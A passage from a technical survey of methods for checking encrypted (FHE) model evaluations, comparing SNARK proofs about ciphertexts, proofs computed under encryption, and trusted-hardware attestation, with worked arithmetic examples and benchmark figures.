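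Bois, Cascudo, Fiore and Kim extended this approach in 2021 with two new homomorphic hashes. Their system still can't prove relinearization or modulus switching. It also skips the step that keeps polynomials short, so each successive multiplication doubles their length. After four, a ciphertext has 17 polynomials instead of two, each 16 times as long, so it is 136 times as large as a fresh one. The noise grows just as quickly. If it starts at 8 bits and its bit length doubles with each multiplication, it reaches 128 bits after four, nearly filling a 137-bit modulus. Atapoor and colleagues show that the feasible depth grows only with log log Q, where Q is the modulus, so a larger modulus adds little depth.

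Rinocchio, which Ganesh, Nitulescu and Soria-Vazquez introduced in 2021, is a SNARK for computations over rings, which include the polynomial arithmetic used in FHE. SNARKs usually rely on the rule that two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, but this rule fails in some rings. For example, modulo 15, x² − 1 has degree 2 but equals zero at 1, 4, 11 and 14. The rule still holds if the random points come from an exceptional set, in which the difference between any two different members has an inverse. The numbers 0, 1 and 2 form such a set modulo 15, and no larger one exists because 3 is the smallest prime factor of 15.

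In the rings that FHE uses, this set has about 2⁶⁰ members, which gives Rinocchio only about 60 bits of soundness per run. Cryptographers usually aim for about 128, so Viand and colleagues ran three separate instances of the protocol in their benchmark. Rinocchio can't efficiently handle the rounding inside relinearization, and only a verifier with a secret key can check its proofs. Needing a secret key isn't a problem in an encrypted test, because usually only the evaluator has to check the proofs.

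### A separate proof for each prime

Atapoor and colleagues included maintenance operations by returning to fields and choosing smaller ones. Each prime in an RNS modulus defines its own field, but at around 30 bits these fields are too small for the usual SNARKs. So the team used SNARKs based on lattice problems, which allow small fields and should resist quantum computers, as the encryption does.

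Their method works as follows:

1. The owner divides the computation into layers, each ending with a multiplication of ciphertexts.
2. Within a layer, the owner makes one proof for each prime.
3. Where modulus switching or relinearization needs a value from another prime's part, the owner adds that value to the public inputs of the proofs.
4. The evaluator checks every proof and confirms that the outputs of one layer match the inputs of the next.

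Smaller fields weaken each check. With 30-bit primes and about a million constraints, a cheater passes one check with probability about 2⁻⁹, so the system runs the check 15 times to bring the cheater's chance of success below 2⁻¹²⁸. With 60-bit primes, four runs would be enough.

The test computation was a small neural network with 100 encrypted inputs, three hidden values and one output. At each of its two steps, the network takes a weighted sum, adds a constant and squares the result. The owner's six proofs took 167 seconds to generate and 0.925 seconds to check, and they totaled 187 kilobytes. The setup took about 40 minutes and produced 11.6 gigabytes of public data. This network does more computation than the 2023 benchmark circuit and took less time to prove, but its polynomials were half as long and its modulus was smaller.

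The system could reveal an owner's secret weights because it sends the client the intermediate ciphertexts, which the client needs to check the proofs. In an encrypted evaluation, the client is the evaluator, who can decrypt these ciphertexts and see the network's hidden values. The evaluator could then work out the weights from these values by choosing suitable test inputs. Masking wouldn't help, because it doesn't change the decrypted values. The implementation also leaves out the SNARK's zero-knowledge part. A private version would have to replace the intermediate ciphertexts with commitments. The owner would also have to prove that the weights are the same in all three fields, which a commitment over a single field can't show.

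### Proving a bootstrap

The method of Atapoor and colleagues covers maintenance operations, so in theory it can handle bootstrapping too. *Verifiable FHE Bootstrapping using SNARKs* (2024), from the FHE software company Zama, reports an actual proof of a TFHE bootstrap. Zama first tried to write the whole operation as one circuit, but even with small test parameters this used up all 128 gigabytes of the machine's memory.

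A TFHE bootstrap is mostly a loop of 600 to 700 similar steps, so the team proved the steps one at a time. Each proof shows that the current step is correct and that the previous proof was valid. The final proof therefore covers the whole loop, and the prover needs little enough memory to run on a laptop. The team used a SNARK called plonky2, which can check its own proofs efficiently, and changed TFHE's modulus to match plonky2's prime.

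One proof still took about 20 minutes on a typical cloud server. According to Kun, an ordinary TFHE bootstrap takes less than 10 milliseconds, so the proof took at least 120,000 times as long. Systems that can prove any program were at least 100 times slower than this. Even a small neural network would need many such proofs.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Efficient Public Verification*, attribute much of this time to emulating polynomial operations in plonky2's field. They start from FHEW, a close relative of TFHE that does nearly all its bootstrapping in a single ring, and write the constraints directly over that ring. For steps that aren't ring operations, they use the same method as the range checks above. To split a number y into bits, for example, the prover supplies x₀, x₁ and so on, and the constraints are

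y = x₀ + 2x₁ + 4x₂ + … and xᵢ·xᵢ = xᵢ for every i.

The number of constraints is then roughly the number of ring operations. Verification time grows with the logarithm of the circuit's size, and proving time grows with its square. Huang and colleagues believe that handling the constraint tables better, which are mostly zeros, could make proving time linear. Their design assumes a public circuit and a server with no secrets, so a model owner would have to add zero-knowledge to protect the weights.

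### Proofs for CKKS

*Verifiable Computation for Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Schemes* (Cascudo, Costache and colleagues, Crypto 2025) presents a proof system designed for CKKS that works directly with ciphertext polynomials and covers key switching and rescaling. CKKS is approximate only in its decrypted results, so an exact proof can cover the ciphertext operations.

The arithmetic part of the proof uses the sum-check protocol, which lets a verifier confirm a long sum without adding it up. For example, the prover might claim that g(x, y) = 2x + 5y + xy sums to 15 over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1.

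1. The prover adds up the cases for y and sends the result as a polynomial in x, which is 5x + 5.
2. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 15. They are 5 and 10.
3. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 3. The claim is now that g(3, 0) + g(3, 1) = 5·3 + 5 = 20.
4. The prover sends g(3, y) = 6 + 8y, and the verifier checks that 6 + 14 = 20.
5. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 4, and checks that g(3, 4) = 6 + 8·4 = 38.

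A prover who claimed a total of 16 would have to send a wrong polynomial in step 1, which could agree with the right one at only one point, so the random choice would almost certainly expose the error. With 30 variables, the sum has about a billion terms, but the protocol takes only 30 rounds. If g contains secret values, a polynomial commitment can supply the value for the last step.

Cascudo and colleagues use a version of GKR, a 2008 protocol that applies sum-checks to a circuit layer by layer. The prover supplies the intermediate values, which lets them flatten any computation to four layers. One multiplication of two CKKS ciphertexts goes through these steps:

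1. **Product:** The owner multiplies the ciphertexts and gets three polynomials, d₀, d₁ and d₂. This is pure arithmetic, and GKR covers it.
2. **Key switching:** The owner has to combine the RNS remainders of d₂ into ordinary integers, which isn't pure arithmetic. The owner supplies the combined polynomial w instead. The proof shows that w has the right remainders and that its coefficients are within range, and GKR covers the rest of the step.
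3. **Rescaling:** The owner divides by one of the primes and rounds. The proof treats this as division with remainder, as in the example with 1009, and needs another range check.

A range check can look up each value in a table of allowed values, but a table of all allowed polynomials would be too large to build. The system therefore breaks each polynomial into small integers and looks those up.

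The system also solves Rinocchio's soundness problem by using a different ring. Modulo each 49-bit prime, the ring's polynomials split into pieces described by four numbers instead of one. This increases the exceptional set from about 2⁴⁹ to about 2¹⁹⁶ members, so one run of the proof is enough. Rescaling normally removes one prime, which changes the ring. In this version of CKKS, rescaling sets that prime's part to zero instead, so the proof can stay in the same ring.

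These changes slow the encrypted computation only slightly. With 16,384-coefficient polynomials and six primes, one multiplication took 8.46 milliseconds, compared with 7.20 milliseconds for ordinary CKKS using an Intel library. A version with pieces of two numbers took 7.39 milliseconds but has a smaller exceptional set.

Proving takes much longer. *Batch, Pack, and Prove*, a 2026 follow-up by Cascudo, Costache and colleagues to *Verifiable Computation for Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Schemes*, puts the range proofs at 25 seconds per multiplication on 48 processor threads. That is about 3,000 times as long as the multiplications in the earlier timings. The earlier paper's abstract describes the overhead of maintenance operations as small. One of the follow-up's examples, a small classifier with 30 inputs and hidden layers of 128 and 64 values, needs 192 ciphertext multiplications,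 so the range proofs alone would take 80 minutes.

The 2025 system was slow because it committed to each small integer as if it were a whole polynomial with N coefficients. A polynomial of that size breaks down into at least N small integers, so the work grew with N². The new version packs many small integers into one polynomial, which makes this part of the commitment about N times faster. It also uses a faster polynomial commitment that handles many polynomials together.

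The new version also commits to a more compact description of the circuit. GKR represents the gates as a table with an entry for every possible combination of inputs and output, whether or not a gate exists there. For the classifier with 192 multiplications, the full table has about 2³⁷ entries, while the compact description has about 2¹⁵.

In both years, Cascudo and colleagues put a question mark beside efficient bootstrapping when they compared their system with others. CKKS bootstrapping consists largely of multiplications, rotations and rescalings, so a large part of the method should carry over, but bootstrapping takes many steps. Until someone shows that proving it is practical, these proofs suit models shallow enough to run without bootstrapping, which excludes most language models.

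A proof might also take less computation if it tolerated small errors. Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, developed a sum-check for real and complex numbers in which the verifier accepts values that are close enough. The verifier is very likely to catch a large error in the claimed total but may miss a small one. This could help with proofs about a deployed model's floating-point arithmetic. It doesn't transfer easily to ciphertexts because they use modular arithmetic, where a tiny change can turn the largest number into the smallest.

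### When checking takes less work than computing

A client who rents a server gains nothing from a proof that takes longer to check than the original computation. Atapoor and colleagues work out when checking is faster in their system. For a network with d layers of width w, computing locally takes work proportional to d·w², and checking takes work proportional to w·d³, so checking takes less work once w is well above d². With 10 layers of width 1,000, it would take about a tenth of the work, ignoring constant factors. An evaluator without the weights can't run the model locally anyway, but can use the comparison to judge whether modest hardware could check thousands of answers.

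*Practical SNARGs for Matrix Multiplications over Encrypted Data* (Tremblay Thibault, Walter and Zhang, 2026) gets much better results by proving only the product of an unencrypted matrix and an encrypted vector. Most of the arithmetic in a language model has this form. The server never multiplies two ciphertexts, so the computation needs no relinearization, and the modulus is a single 64-bit prime throughout.

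Their proof also uses ring switching, an earlier technique that cheaply turns a statement about polynomials into one about numbers. FHE polynomials wrap around at Xᴺ + 1. With N = 2, for example, X² becomes −1, and (2 + 3X)(4 + X) = 5 + 14X. The prover adds the multiple of X² + 1 that the wrapping removed, which gives an ordinary equation:

(2 + 3X)(4 + X) = (5 + 14X) + 3(X² + 1).

The verifier then picks a random point, say X = 10, where both sides equal 448. A standard sum-check over a field can finish the proof without emulating the ring.

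The proofs were between 183 and 250 kilobytes and took up to about 102 seconds to generate. Once the two numbers that set the matrix's size reached 2⁷ and 2⁸, the client could encrypt, check and decrypt in less time than it would take to compute the product without encryption. At that size, the prover needed only seconds. Tremblay Thibault and colleagues describe this as the first verifiable homomorphic encryption protocol to save the client time at scale. Its parameters give about 100 bits of security, less than the usual 128.

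The matrix is public in this protocol, so an owner with secret weights can't use it unchanged. *Succinctly Verifiable Computation over Additively-Homomorphically Encrypted Data* (2026) provides the missing privacy for a simpler kind of encryption. It gives a zero-knowledge proof that a ciphertext was computed by applying a known formula to the client's ciphertexts and to private inputs that match published commitments. An evaluator needs to prove something close to this, with the weights as the private inputs. But additive encryption can't multiply two encrypted values, so it can handle the toy model's w·x + 1 but not attention.

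## Running the proof inside the encryption

Proofs about ciphertexts take so long mainly because they have to cover every rounding, digit split and key switch. The owner can avoid this by proving a statement about the messages instead, such as 3·4 = 12. The owner can't read these numbers, but it can run the proving program on them under encryption, just as it runs the model. The evaluator receives an encrypted answer and an encrypted proof, decrypts both, and checks the proof like any unencrypted one.

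In the earlier estimate for a full-size BGV multiplication, the range checks alone needed nearly 7 million constraints. The same multiplication acts on at most 8,192 packed messages, so a proof about the messages needs at most that many constraints, over 800 times fewer. Relinearization, modulus switching and bootstrapping add no constraints because they don't change the messages.

### Making the prover's work cheap enough

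The drawback is that every calculation in the proof software becomes an operation on ciphertexts, and multiplying two ciphertexts uses up a level. A suitable proof system therefore uses mostly additions and multiplications by public numbers.

The owner commits to an encrypted value by hashing its ciphertext. This also fixes the message, because a ciphertext decrypts to only one message under the evaluator's key. The owner therefore doesn't need to compute the hash under encryption, which would be far too slow.

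To be sound, a proof also needs random challenges from a very large field, often with about 2²⁵⁶ elements, but a large plaintext modulus makes the noise in FHE grow faster. *HELIOPOLIS* (Aranha, Costache and colleagues, 2024) uses the small prime 65,537 as the plaintext modulus and represents each element of the large field with 16 ciphertexts, which gives 65,537¹⁶, or about 2²⁵⁶, possible values.

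### Checking an encrypted table

HELIOPOLIS is based on interactive oracle proofs, in which the prover sends long tables and the verifier reads only a few entries. The tables encode the computation's values as polynomials, and the verifier checks the computation by testing equations between those polynomials at random points. This works only if each table comes from a low-degree polynomial, so the verifier tests for that with a protocol called FRI.

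Take the polynomial 3 + 2X, with arithmetic modulo 17. At the points 1, −1, 4 and −4, its values are 5, 1, 11 and 12. The verifier sends a random number α, say 5, and the prover combines the values at each x and −x:

(f(x) + f(−x))/2 + α·(f(x) − f(−x))/(2x).

Both pairs give 3 + 5·2 = 13. This folding step halves the table and reduces the line to a constant. If the third entry were 12 instead of 11, the second pair would give 12, and the folded table (13, 12) would not be constant. A longer table takes more rounds of folding, each with a new α.

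The formula only adds table entries and multiplies them by public numbers, so the owner can apply it to encryptions of 5, 1, 11 and 12 without knowing those values.

### HELIOPOLIS step by step

With the interaction replaced by hashing, an encrypted evaluation would go as follows:

1. The evaluator chooses encryption parameters with enough levels for both the model and the proof, encrypts the test item and sends it.
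2. The owner runs the model and keeps every intermediate value. Those that depend on the item are ciphertexts, while the weights stay readable to the owner.
3. The owner treats the values as polynomials and computes each polynomial at many extra points, under encryption where necessary. The resulting table is 2 to 16 times as long as the polynomial, so an error shows up in many places.
4. The owner puts each table's ciphertexts into a Merkle tree and publishes the root.
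5. The owner hashes the roots to get the random challenges, mixes the tables into one, and folds it repeatedly, committing to each folded table.
6. Another hash determines which entries to open. The owner sends those ciphertexts with their Merkle paths, along with the whole of the last, short table.
7. The evaluator checks the paths, decrypts the opened entries, and tests whether they fold correctly and satisfy the model's equations. If they do, the evaluator accepts the decrypted answer.

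Cheon and Jang could forge results in VERITAS because its checks relied on secrets inside the ciphertexts, and the server could use those secrets without reading them. HELIOPOLIS has no such secrets. Its challenges are public, and the owner learns them only after committing. Aranha and colleagues prove that encryption gives a cheater essentially no advantage, because anyone who could fool the encrypted version of the proof could also fool the ordinary one. They could make a key pair, run the encrypted attack privately, and decrypt its messages before sending them.

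When the tables are 16 times as long as the polynomial, the evaluator makes 26 random checks. A bad table passes each check with a probability of about 1/16, so it passes all 26 with a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁴. These figures depend on a conjecture about FRI from earlier work.

Much of the paper is about reducing depth, the number of multiplications done in a row. For a polynomial with 2¹⁷ coefficients, the standard algorithms have a depth of about 35, which requires a ciphertext modulus of at least 700 bits. Aranha and colleagues rearranged the arithmetic so that computing the long table takes a depth of 2 to 6 and all the folding takes a depth of 1, though this requires more operations in total. They also move the opened entries into much smaller ciphertexts, which reduces the work of decryption by a factor of up to 128.

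The measurements cover only FRI. For a polynomial with 2,048 coefficients and a table of 32,768 entries, the owner's part took 43 minutes on one processor thread, and checking took less than 0.2 seconds. The team estimates that a large server could cut the 43 minutes to less than a minute. The prototype didn't prove a neural network or any other complete circuit. It also used a BGV library to build the table and a TFHE library to fold it, without connecting the two.

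### Complete proofs under encryption

Gama, Heydari Beni and colleagues give the first estimates for a complete proof in *Blind zkSNARKs for Private Proof Delegation and Verifiable Computation over Encrypted Data*. They call such proofs blind, after blind signatures, in which someone signs a message without seeing it. An earlier theoretical framework for proving statements about hidden values had no working version. Aranha and colleagues fault it for considering only the decryption of fresh ciphertexts, because computing a real proof adds noise at every step.

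Gama and colleagues adapt Fractal, an existing zkSNARK whose prover does mostly linear work. Their encryption scheme, GBFV, can pack elements of a field of size about 2¹²⁸ directly into a ciphertext, so they don't need to spread each element over 16 ciphertexts. They estimate that a powerful machine could prove 2²⁰ constraints, about a million, in 20 minutes. They say the approach in HELIOPOLIS only reaches 2¹⁴ constraints.

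Unlike ordinary proofs, blind proofs also require that the positions the verifier opens not depend on values it has already opened. The owner can't read those values and so couldn't work out which positions come next. Gama and colleagues know of no proof system of this type that breaks this rule.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lasagne*, put the blind version of Fractal at 9.26 hours for a circuit with 2²⁰ gates, and a later system, Phalanx, at 2.27 hours. Their own system took 6 to 12 minutes on a single core for a circuit of that size with 16 layers, or 4 to 5 minutes when the circuit did the same work in 16 slots at once. They also applied it to face recognition.

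### Laminate

*Laminate* (Peshawaria, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses GKR, the layer-by-layer protocol that Cascudo and colleagues apply to CKKS ciphertexts, but applies it to the underlying messages. The toy model shows how a sum-check works when the prover can't read the item. The item (3, 4) is written as the line 3 + X, which equals 3 at X = 0 and 4 at X = 1, and the weights (2, 5) as 2 + 3X. The weighted sum, 26, is the product of the two lines at X = 0 plus their product at X = 1.

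1. The owner multiplies the encrypted line by the weights and returns the encrypted coefficients of 6 + 11X + 3X², with the encrypted total.
2. The evaluator decrypts them and checks that the values at 0 and 1, which are 6 and 20, add up to 26.
3. The evaluator picks a random point, say X = 10, where the polynomial equals 416.
4. The evaluator computes 3 + 10 = 13 from the item and gets 2 + 3·10 = 32 from the owner's commitment to the weights. Since 13·32 = 416, the answer passes.

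An owner who ran the weights (1, 1) would return 3 + X with a total of 7. This would pass the first check, but at X = 10 the polynomial equals 13 instead of 416.

In a deep model, GKR connects each layer's claim to the one before it, so the owner doesn't have to commit to the intermediate values. Laminate therefore avoids the long encrypted tables that HELIOPOLIS needs for those values, which saves a lot of work. The proof adds a fixed number of levels, however deep the model is.

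According to Peshawaria and colleagues, earlier systems of this kind lost much of the benefit of packing. Laminate works on all of a ciphertext's slots at once, both when running the model and when producing the proof. It has a variant for "laned" circuits, in which every slot runs the same circuit and the slots never interact. An encrypted test could use this variant by putting a different test item in each slot. The evaluator would then get thousands of answers from one run, but the owner would need a separate ciphertext for each number in the model's input.

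GKR produces many short messages, and sending each in its own ciphertext would waste most of the slots, so Laminate packs them together. The first versions of the paper had an error in this step that let a server cheat, and the team describes an attack that exploits it. The May 2026 correction adds a random test of the packed ciphertexts and makes the proofs larger, so the proof sizes reported in earlier versions are too low. In October 2026, the team replaced its estimated running times with measurements from a C++ implementation.

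The test circuits had 2³⁴ gates, or about 17 billion. That is roughly the number of additions and multiplications that an 8-billion-parameter language model performs for one token, though a language model also has steps that are harder to run under encryption. With the smaller proofs, the server did 21 to 33 times as much work as with FHE alone, so an encrypted computation that takes an hour would take about a day with a proof.

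| System | What the owner proves | Owner's time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELIOPOLIS | FRI only, for 2,048 coefficients | 43 minutes on one thread | Not comparable |
| Blind Fractal | 2²⁰ constraints | 20 minutes on a powerful machine (estimate by Gama and colleagues); 9.26 hours (Zhang and colleagues) | Not given |
| Phalanx | 2²⁰ gates | 2.27 hours | 61.4 MB |
| Lasagne | 2²⁰ gates | 6 to 12 minutes on one core | 30 MB |
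| Laminate, smaller proofs | 2³⁴ gates | 21 to 33 times FHE alone | 52 to 54 MB |
| Laminate, larger proofs | 2³⁴ gates | 10 to 14 times FHE alone | Over 54 MB |

The CKKS range proofs in Cascudo and colleagues' 2025 system took about 3,000 times as long as the multiplications they covered.

At 2³⁴ gates, a Laminate client needs much less time than running the circuit would take. This advantage should grow with the size of the circuit. If the depth stays bounded, the proof's size grows with log² n plus the length of a ciphertext polynomial, where n is the number of gates. Going from 2²⁰ to 2³⁴ gates raises log² n from 400 to 1,156, while the work of running the circuit grows 16,384-fold. For HELIOPOLIS, Aranha and colleagues put the break-even point at polynomials with about 2¹⁷ coefficients.

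### How the two orders compare

| | Proof about ciphertexts | Proof computed under encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Who can check it | Anyone, in most systems | The holder of the decryption key |
| Encryption schemes | All the main ones, including CKKS | BGV, BFV and TFHE |
| Bootstrapping | The proof has to cover it, which is slow | Nothing to prove |
| Owner's secret weights | A zero-knowledge proof hides them | The owner must mask everything the evaluator opens |
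| Malicious owner | The evaluator can reject a bad ciphertext before decrypting | The evaluator has to decrypt first |

Only the evaluator can check the proof. This matters mainly in a dispute, because if the evaluator rejects the owner's answers, the owner can't show anyone else that the proof was valid. Gama and colleagues solve this with a proof of decryption, which shows that certain messages match certain ciphertexts without revealing the key. It takes seconds to make for thousands of ciphertexts and is 13 kilobytes long. But anyone who checks the combined proof can read the public part of the statement, so the evaluator would have to keep the test items out of that part.

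The lack of support for CKKS is a bigger problem, since most encrypted language models use it. One example is *Cerium* (2025), a system for encrypted inference on several graphics processors, and its security goals don't include integrity. Aranha and colleagues explain that oracle proofs need exact arithmetic, which CKKS doesn't offer. In the FRI example, reading 12 instead of 11 turned a valid table into an invalid one, so small CKKS errors would make an honest owner fail. The approximate sum-check of Bitan and colleagues might fit here, because the messages are real numbers, but it can miss small errors.

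An owner could instead run the model on integers in BGV or BFV, but those integers grow quickly. The product of two 8-bit numbers can be as large as 65,025, just under a plaintext modulus of 65,537. CKKS keeps its numbers small by rescaling, but BGV and BFV have no equally efficient way to round a message.

The encrypted proof's clearest advantage is in bootstrapping, which Cascudo and colleagues list as efficient for HELIOPOLIS. The owner can bootstrap as often as the model requires without changing the statement to prove.

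### Hiding and fixing the weights

The sum-check above reveals the weights to the evaluator, who knows 3 + X and can divide 6 + 11X + 3X² by it to get 2 + 3X. The values of 2 + 3X at X = 0 and X = 1 are the weights, 2 and 5. An owner who wants to keep the weights secret therefore has to add random masks to what the evaluator decrypts. Peshawaria and colleagues don't list hiding the server's inputs among Laminate's properties.

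Aranha and colleagues describe several precautions for a server with a private model. The owner mixes a random table into the tables that FRI tests, so that the opened values reveal nothing about the rest. The owner also masks every ciphertext the evaluator might open, using encryptions of zero with enough noise to hide traces of the weights. Packing causes a further leak, because decrypting a ciphertext that holds thousands of values reveals all of them, even if the evaluator is entitled to only one. Moving the requested values into a separate small ciphertext prevents this.

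These precautions assume that the evaluator follows the protocol. An evaluator who sends malformed ciphertexts might still extract information about the weights. Preventing this would require the evaluator to prove in zero knowledge that the encrypted items are well formed, with noise within the agreed limits.

HELIOPOLIS also has the gap that Viand and colleagues describe, because its definition of soundness allows any answer that some set of weights would give. Closing the gap should be fairly easy because the owner can read the weights. The owner can build the table of weights and commit to it once, before the test and without encryption, and every later proof can refer to it. Proofs for customers may even be able to use the same commitment. Gama and colleagues build their field from a 64-bit prime, and FlashProve also works over a 64-bit prime field. If the two systems used the same prime,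 the owner might not need a separate proof that two commitments contain the same weights.

### Decrypting before checking

Suppose an owner commits to the oversized weights (20, −10) from the earlier example, so noise makes the evaluator decrypt 22 instead of 21. A proof about messages fails because the committed weights give 21, so the evaluator never scores the corrupted answer. A proof about ciphertexts would still pass if it had no range clause.

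But the owner also learns from the failure that the noise went past 32, and the noise depends on the secret errors in the evaluator's ciphertexts. An owner could choose other weights, or include an altered ciphertext among those the evaluator will decrypt, and learn a little more from each acceptance or rejection. With a publicly checkable proof about ciphertexts, a failed check reveals nothing new to the owner, who could have run the same check without the key.

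Tremblay Thibault and colleagues therefore classify proofs computed under encryption as secure only against passive servers, and proofs about ciphertexts as secure against active ones. Walter's *What Have SNARGs Ever Done for FHE?* defines what a proof about ciphertexts adds to the client's privacy. If the client keeps its own input ciphertexts and checks each result against them and the agreed function, its privacy is better protected against a malicious server than with FHE alone. The analysis covers exact schemes and leaves CKKS for later work. Walter names HELIOPOLIS as the exception among the proof-based systems because it doesn't prove the operations on ciphertexts.

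An evaluator who uses an encrypted proof must therefore keep the owner from learning which answers failed. This is feasible if the owner hears nothing until the test ends, but even a single verdict on the whole test gives the owner some information.

### Which one to use

The evaluator should ask for a proof about ciphertexts when a small network runs in CKKS without bootstrapping, or in any test where the owner may try to steal the items, as a rival state might. These proofs still lack a practical way to cover bootstrapping, and they take so long that a test of more than a few items would be hard to complete.

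Laminate's approach looks more promising for private committed weights if the model can run on integers and the evaluator can withhold its reactions. It has much lower overhead, and the proof doesn't have to cover bootstrapping. It would first need masks like those in HELIOPOLIS and a commitment to the weights, and someone would have to measure the combination on a real model. Neither approach is ready for a large language model.

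## Using attested hardware for integrity

An evaluator who can't wait for such proofs can rely on hardware instead. Secure enclaves like the one in Trask and colleagues' Gemini test are generally called trusted execution environments (TEEs). A TEE can sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program it ran and the data it ran it on. If the owner runs the encrypted test inside a TEE, the attestation can replace a proof.

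### Separating secrecy from integrity

When a TEE loads a program, it computes the program's hash, known as a measurement. It later signs the measurement and any data the program adds, using a key tied to the hardware, and the manufacturer's certificate shows that the key belongs to a genuine device. For the toy model, the attested program would:

1. check that the weights lie between 0 and 7,
2. compute the commitment C from W and r,
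3. run Eval on c_x, including the masking, and
4. put hashes of c_x, C and c_y in the attestation.

One program handles W from start to finish, so the range, commitment and Eval clauses all refer to the same weights.

In the Gemini test, the enclave had to keep the prompts secret as well as run the right program. Drucker and Gueron made an early case for combining FHE with a TEE in *Achieving trustworthy Homomorphic Encryption by combining it with a Trusted Execution Environment*. If FHE protects the test items, someone who reads the TEE's memory finds only ciphertexts and weights, both of which the model owner already has if the machine is theirs.

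The attested program is ordinary code, so rounding, key switching and bootstrapping need no special treatment. The program could also compute two commitments in different formats and attest that they contain the same weights, which would link the encrypted test to FlashProve's proofs for customers.

But a measurement only identifies a program. In *Attestable Audit*, Imamura (2026) points out that someone who can't see the code can't tell from its hash what it does. If the architecture is public, the evaluator can compile the program and compute the expected measurement. For secret code, Imamura proposes two more TEE programs, both open to inspection. One compiles the secret source code and attests the resulting measurement, and the other runs agreed checks on the same code and attests the results. The second program also works on model weights. An owner could run a public benchmark on the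 committed weights, which would make it harder to commit to a much weaker model. The benchmark wouldn't expose a model trained to fail on topics it leaves out. The evaluator should choose the checks, because an owner could run many and show only the favorable results.

### CHEX-MIX and the cost of early enclaves

*CHEX-MIX* (Natarajan, Dai and two colleagues, 2021) considers three parties: a client with private data, a company with a private model, and a cloud provider that neither trusts. Homomorphic encryption hides the client's data, while a TEE hides the model from the cloud provider and protects the computation from tampering. A leak from the TEE would therefore expose the model but not the client's data. *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (Drean, Jepsen and colleagues, 2024) puts the overhead at 142%, for a total of about 2.4 times the work of plain FHE.

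Viand and colleagues rebuilt CHEX-MIX on Intel's SGX enclaves for their 2023 benchmark. The most demanding circuit took 1.26 seconds in the enclave, which is 90 times as long as the 0.014 seconds for plain FHE but about 500 times faster than proving the circuit with Groth16.

Drean and colleagues suspect that the slowdown came mainly from using first-generation SGX, which had only 128 megabytes of protected memory. A ciphertext in the benchmark takes up about 0.4 megabytes, so some 340 would fit if the memory held nothing else. A ciphertext with 65,536 coefficients and 30 primes, a plausible size for CKKS with bootstrapping, takes up 31 megabytes, so only four would fit. The processor has to encrypt whatever doesn't fit, move it to ordinary memory, and decrypt and check it when the program uses it again. Memory may not explain the whole slowdown, because a bare multiplication of two ciphertexts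 slowed by a similar factor, from 0.002 to 0.154 seconds.

The factor of 90 is out of date. When Drean and colleagues ran the same circuit on second-generation SGX, it took 15% longer than without an enclave. On Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, they found no slowdown.

A language model would also need graphics processors or other accelerators, which may lie outside the TEE. Viand and colleagues describe a way to let untrusted hardware multiply ciphertexts while the enclave only checks the results. In the earlier BGV example, the ciphertexts (100, 723) and (50, 334) had a product with the parts 331, 938 and 964. As polynomials, this means

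(723 − 100Y)(334 − 50Y) = 331 − 938Y + 964Y² (mod 1009).

The enclave receives the three parts, picks a random Y, say 2, and finds that both sides equal 293. A wrong product would pass for at most two of the 1,009 possible values of Y, and real schemes have about 2⁶⁰ possible values. The check doesn't need to be zero-knowledge because the enclave and the accelerator are both on the owner's side. Using this check made batches of multiplications about twice as fast in SGX. Steps that involve rounding would still have to run inside the enclave or be checked another way.

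### Argos: an enclave with nothing to hide

Drean and colleagues built a TEE called Argos specifically for verifiable FHE. Ordinary TEEs have been vulnerable to side-channel attacks, in which one program infers another's secrets from how the other program affects shared parts of the processor. For example, an attacker can fill the processor's cache with its own data, wait for the victim to run, and then time memory accesses to see which data the victim displaced. Researchers have used such attacks to extract attestation keys.

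Side channels let an attacker read secrets but not change a computation. In an FHE computation, the attestation key is the only secret the server needs to protect from its own operator. Argos hides only this key, keeping it in a trusted platform module (TPM), a separate security chip found in most computers. The chip has its own memory and shares no cache with the processor, so software on the processor has nothing to observe.

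A run produces an attested transcript as follows:

1. When the machine starts Argos, a processor feature hashes the security monitor, a small program that isolates the enclave from the operating system. The TPM stores the hash.
2. The monitor loads the enclave program and adds its measurement to the transcript. This covers the FHE circuit, the encryption parameters, the software library and the program's starting state.
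3. During the run, the monitor adds a hash of every message the enclave receives or sends.
4. After the last output, the TPM signs the transcript's hash along with the monitor's.
5. The client checks the TPM's certificate, both programs' hashes, and the hashes of its own input and the result. It decrypts only if everything matches.

With most TEEs, a client has to check the attestation before sending any data, because the TEE will decrypt it. An Argos client can send ciphertexts first and check the attestation later, so one signature can cover a batch of computations. Batching saves time because the TPM takes 196 milliseconds to sign, over a thousand times as long as software on the main processor.

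The evaluator has to trust the processor, the TPM, the monitor's 18,000 lines of code and the FHE program, which brings the trusted code to between 40,000 and 60,000 lines. The evaluator doesn't have to trust the 28 million lines of Linux or the 1.5 million lines of startup firmware. When the server supplies data, Argos can check that the data is in range and add a commitment to the transcript. A model's owner could use this for the weights.

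Drean and colleagues tested Argos on a 2017 Dell desktop with 8 gigabytes of memory, using one processor thread and the BFV scheme:

| Task | Plain FHE | With Argos, before signing | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most demanding circuit from the 2023 benchmark | 4.38 ms | 4.45 ms | 2% |
| Private lookup in a database of about a million entries | 1.59 s | 1.61 s | 1% |
| Private comparison of one item with a set of about a million | 3.23 s | 3.50 s | 8% |

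The average increase for the three benchmark circuits was 3%. These figures exclude the signature, which takes 44 times as long as the circuit in the first row. Signing after every comparison would raise the third row's increase to about 15%. An encrypted language model takes minutes or more to answer, so a signature would add little to the total time.

Hashing the lookup database of about 134 megabytes took 0.47 seconds. At that rate, hashing a model with 400 billion 4-bit weights, or 200 gigabytes, would take about 12 minutes and would be done once per test. But nobody has shown that Argos works at this scale. The experiments included no neural network, and the largest enclave had 4 gigabytes of memory.

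### Stealing the key that signs attestations

All of this depends on the owner being unable to forge an attestation. In 2023, Viand and colleagues wrote that attestation had mostly resisted practical attacks, but researchers have since found several cheap ways to break it.

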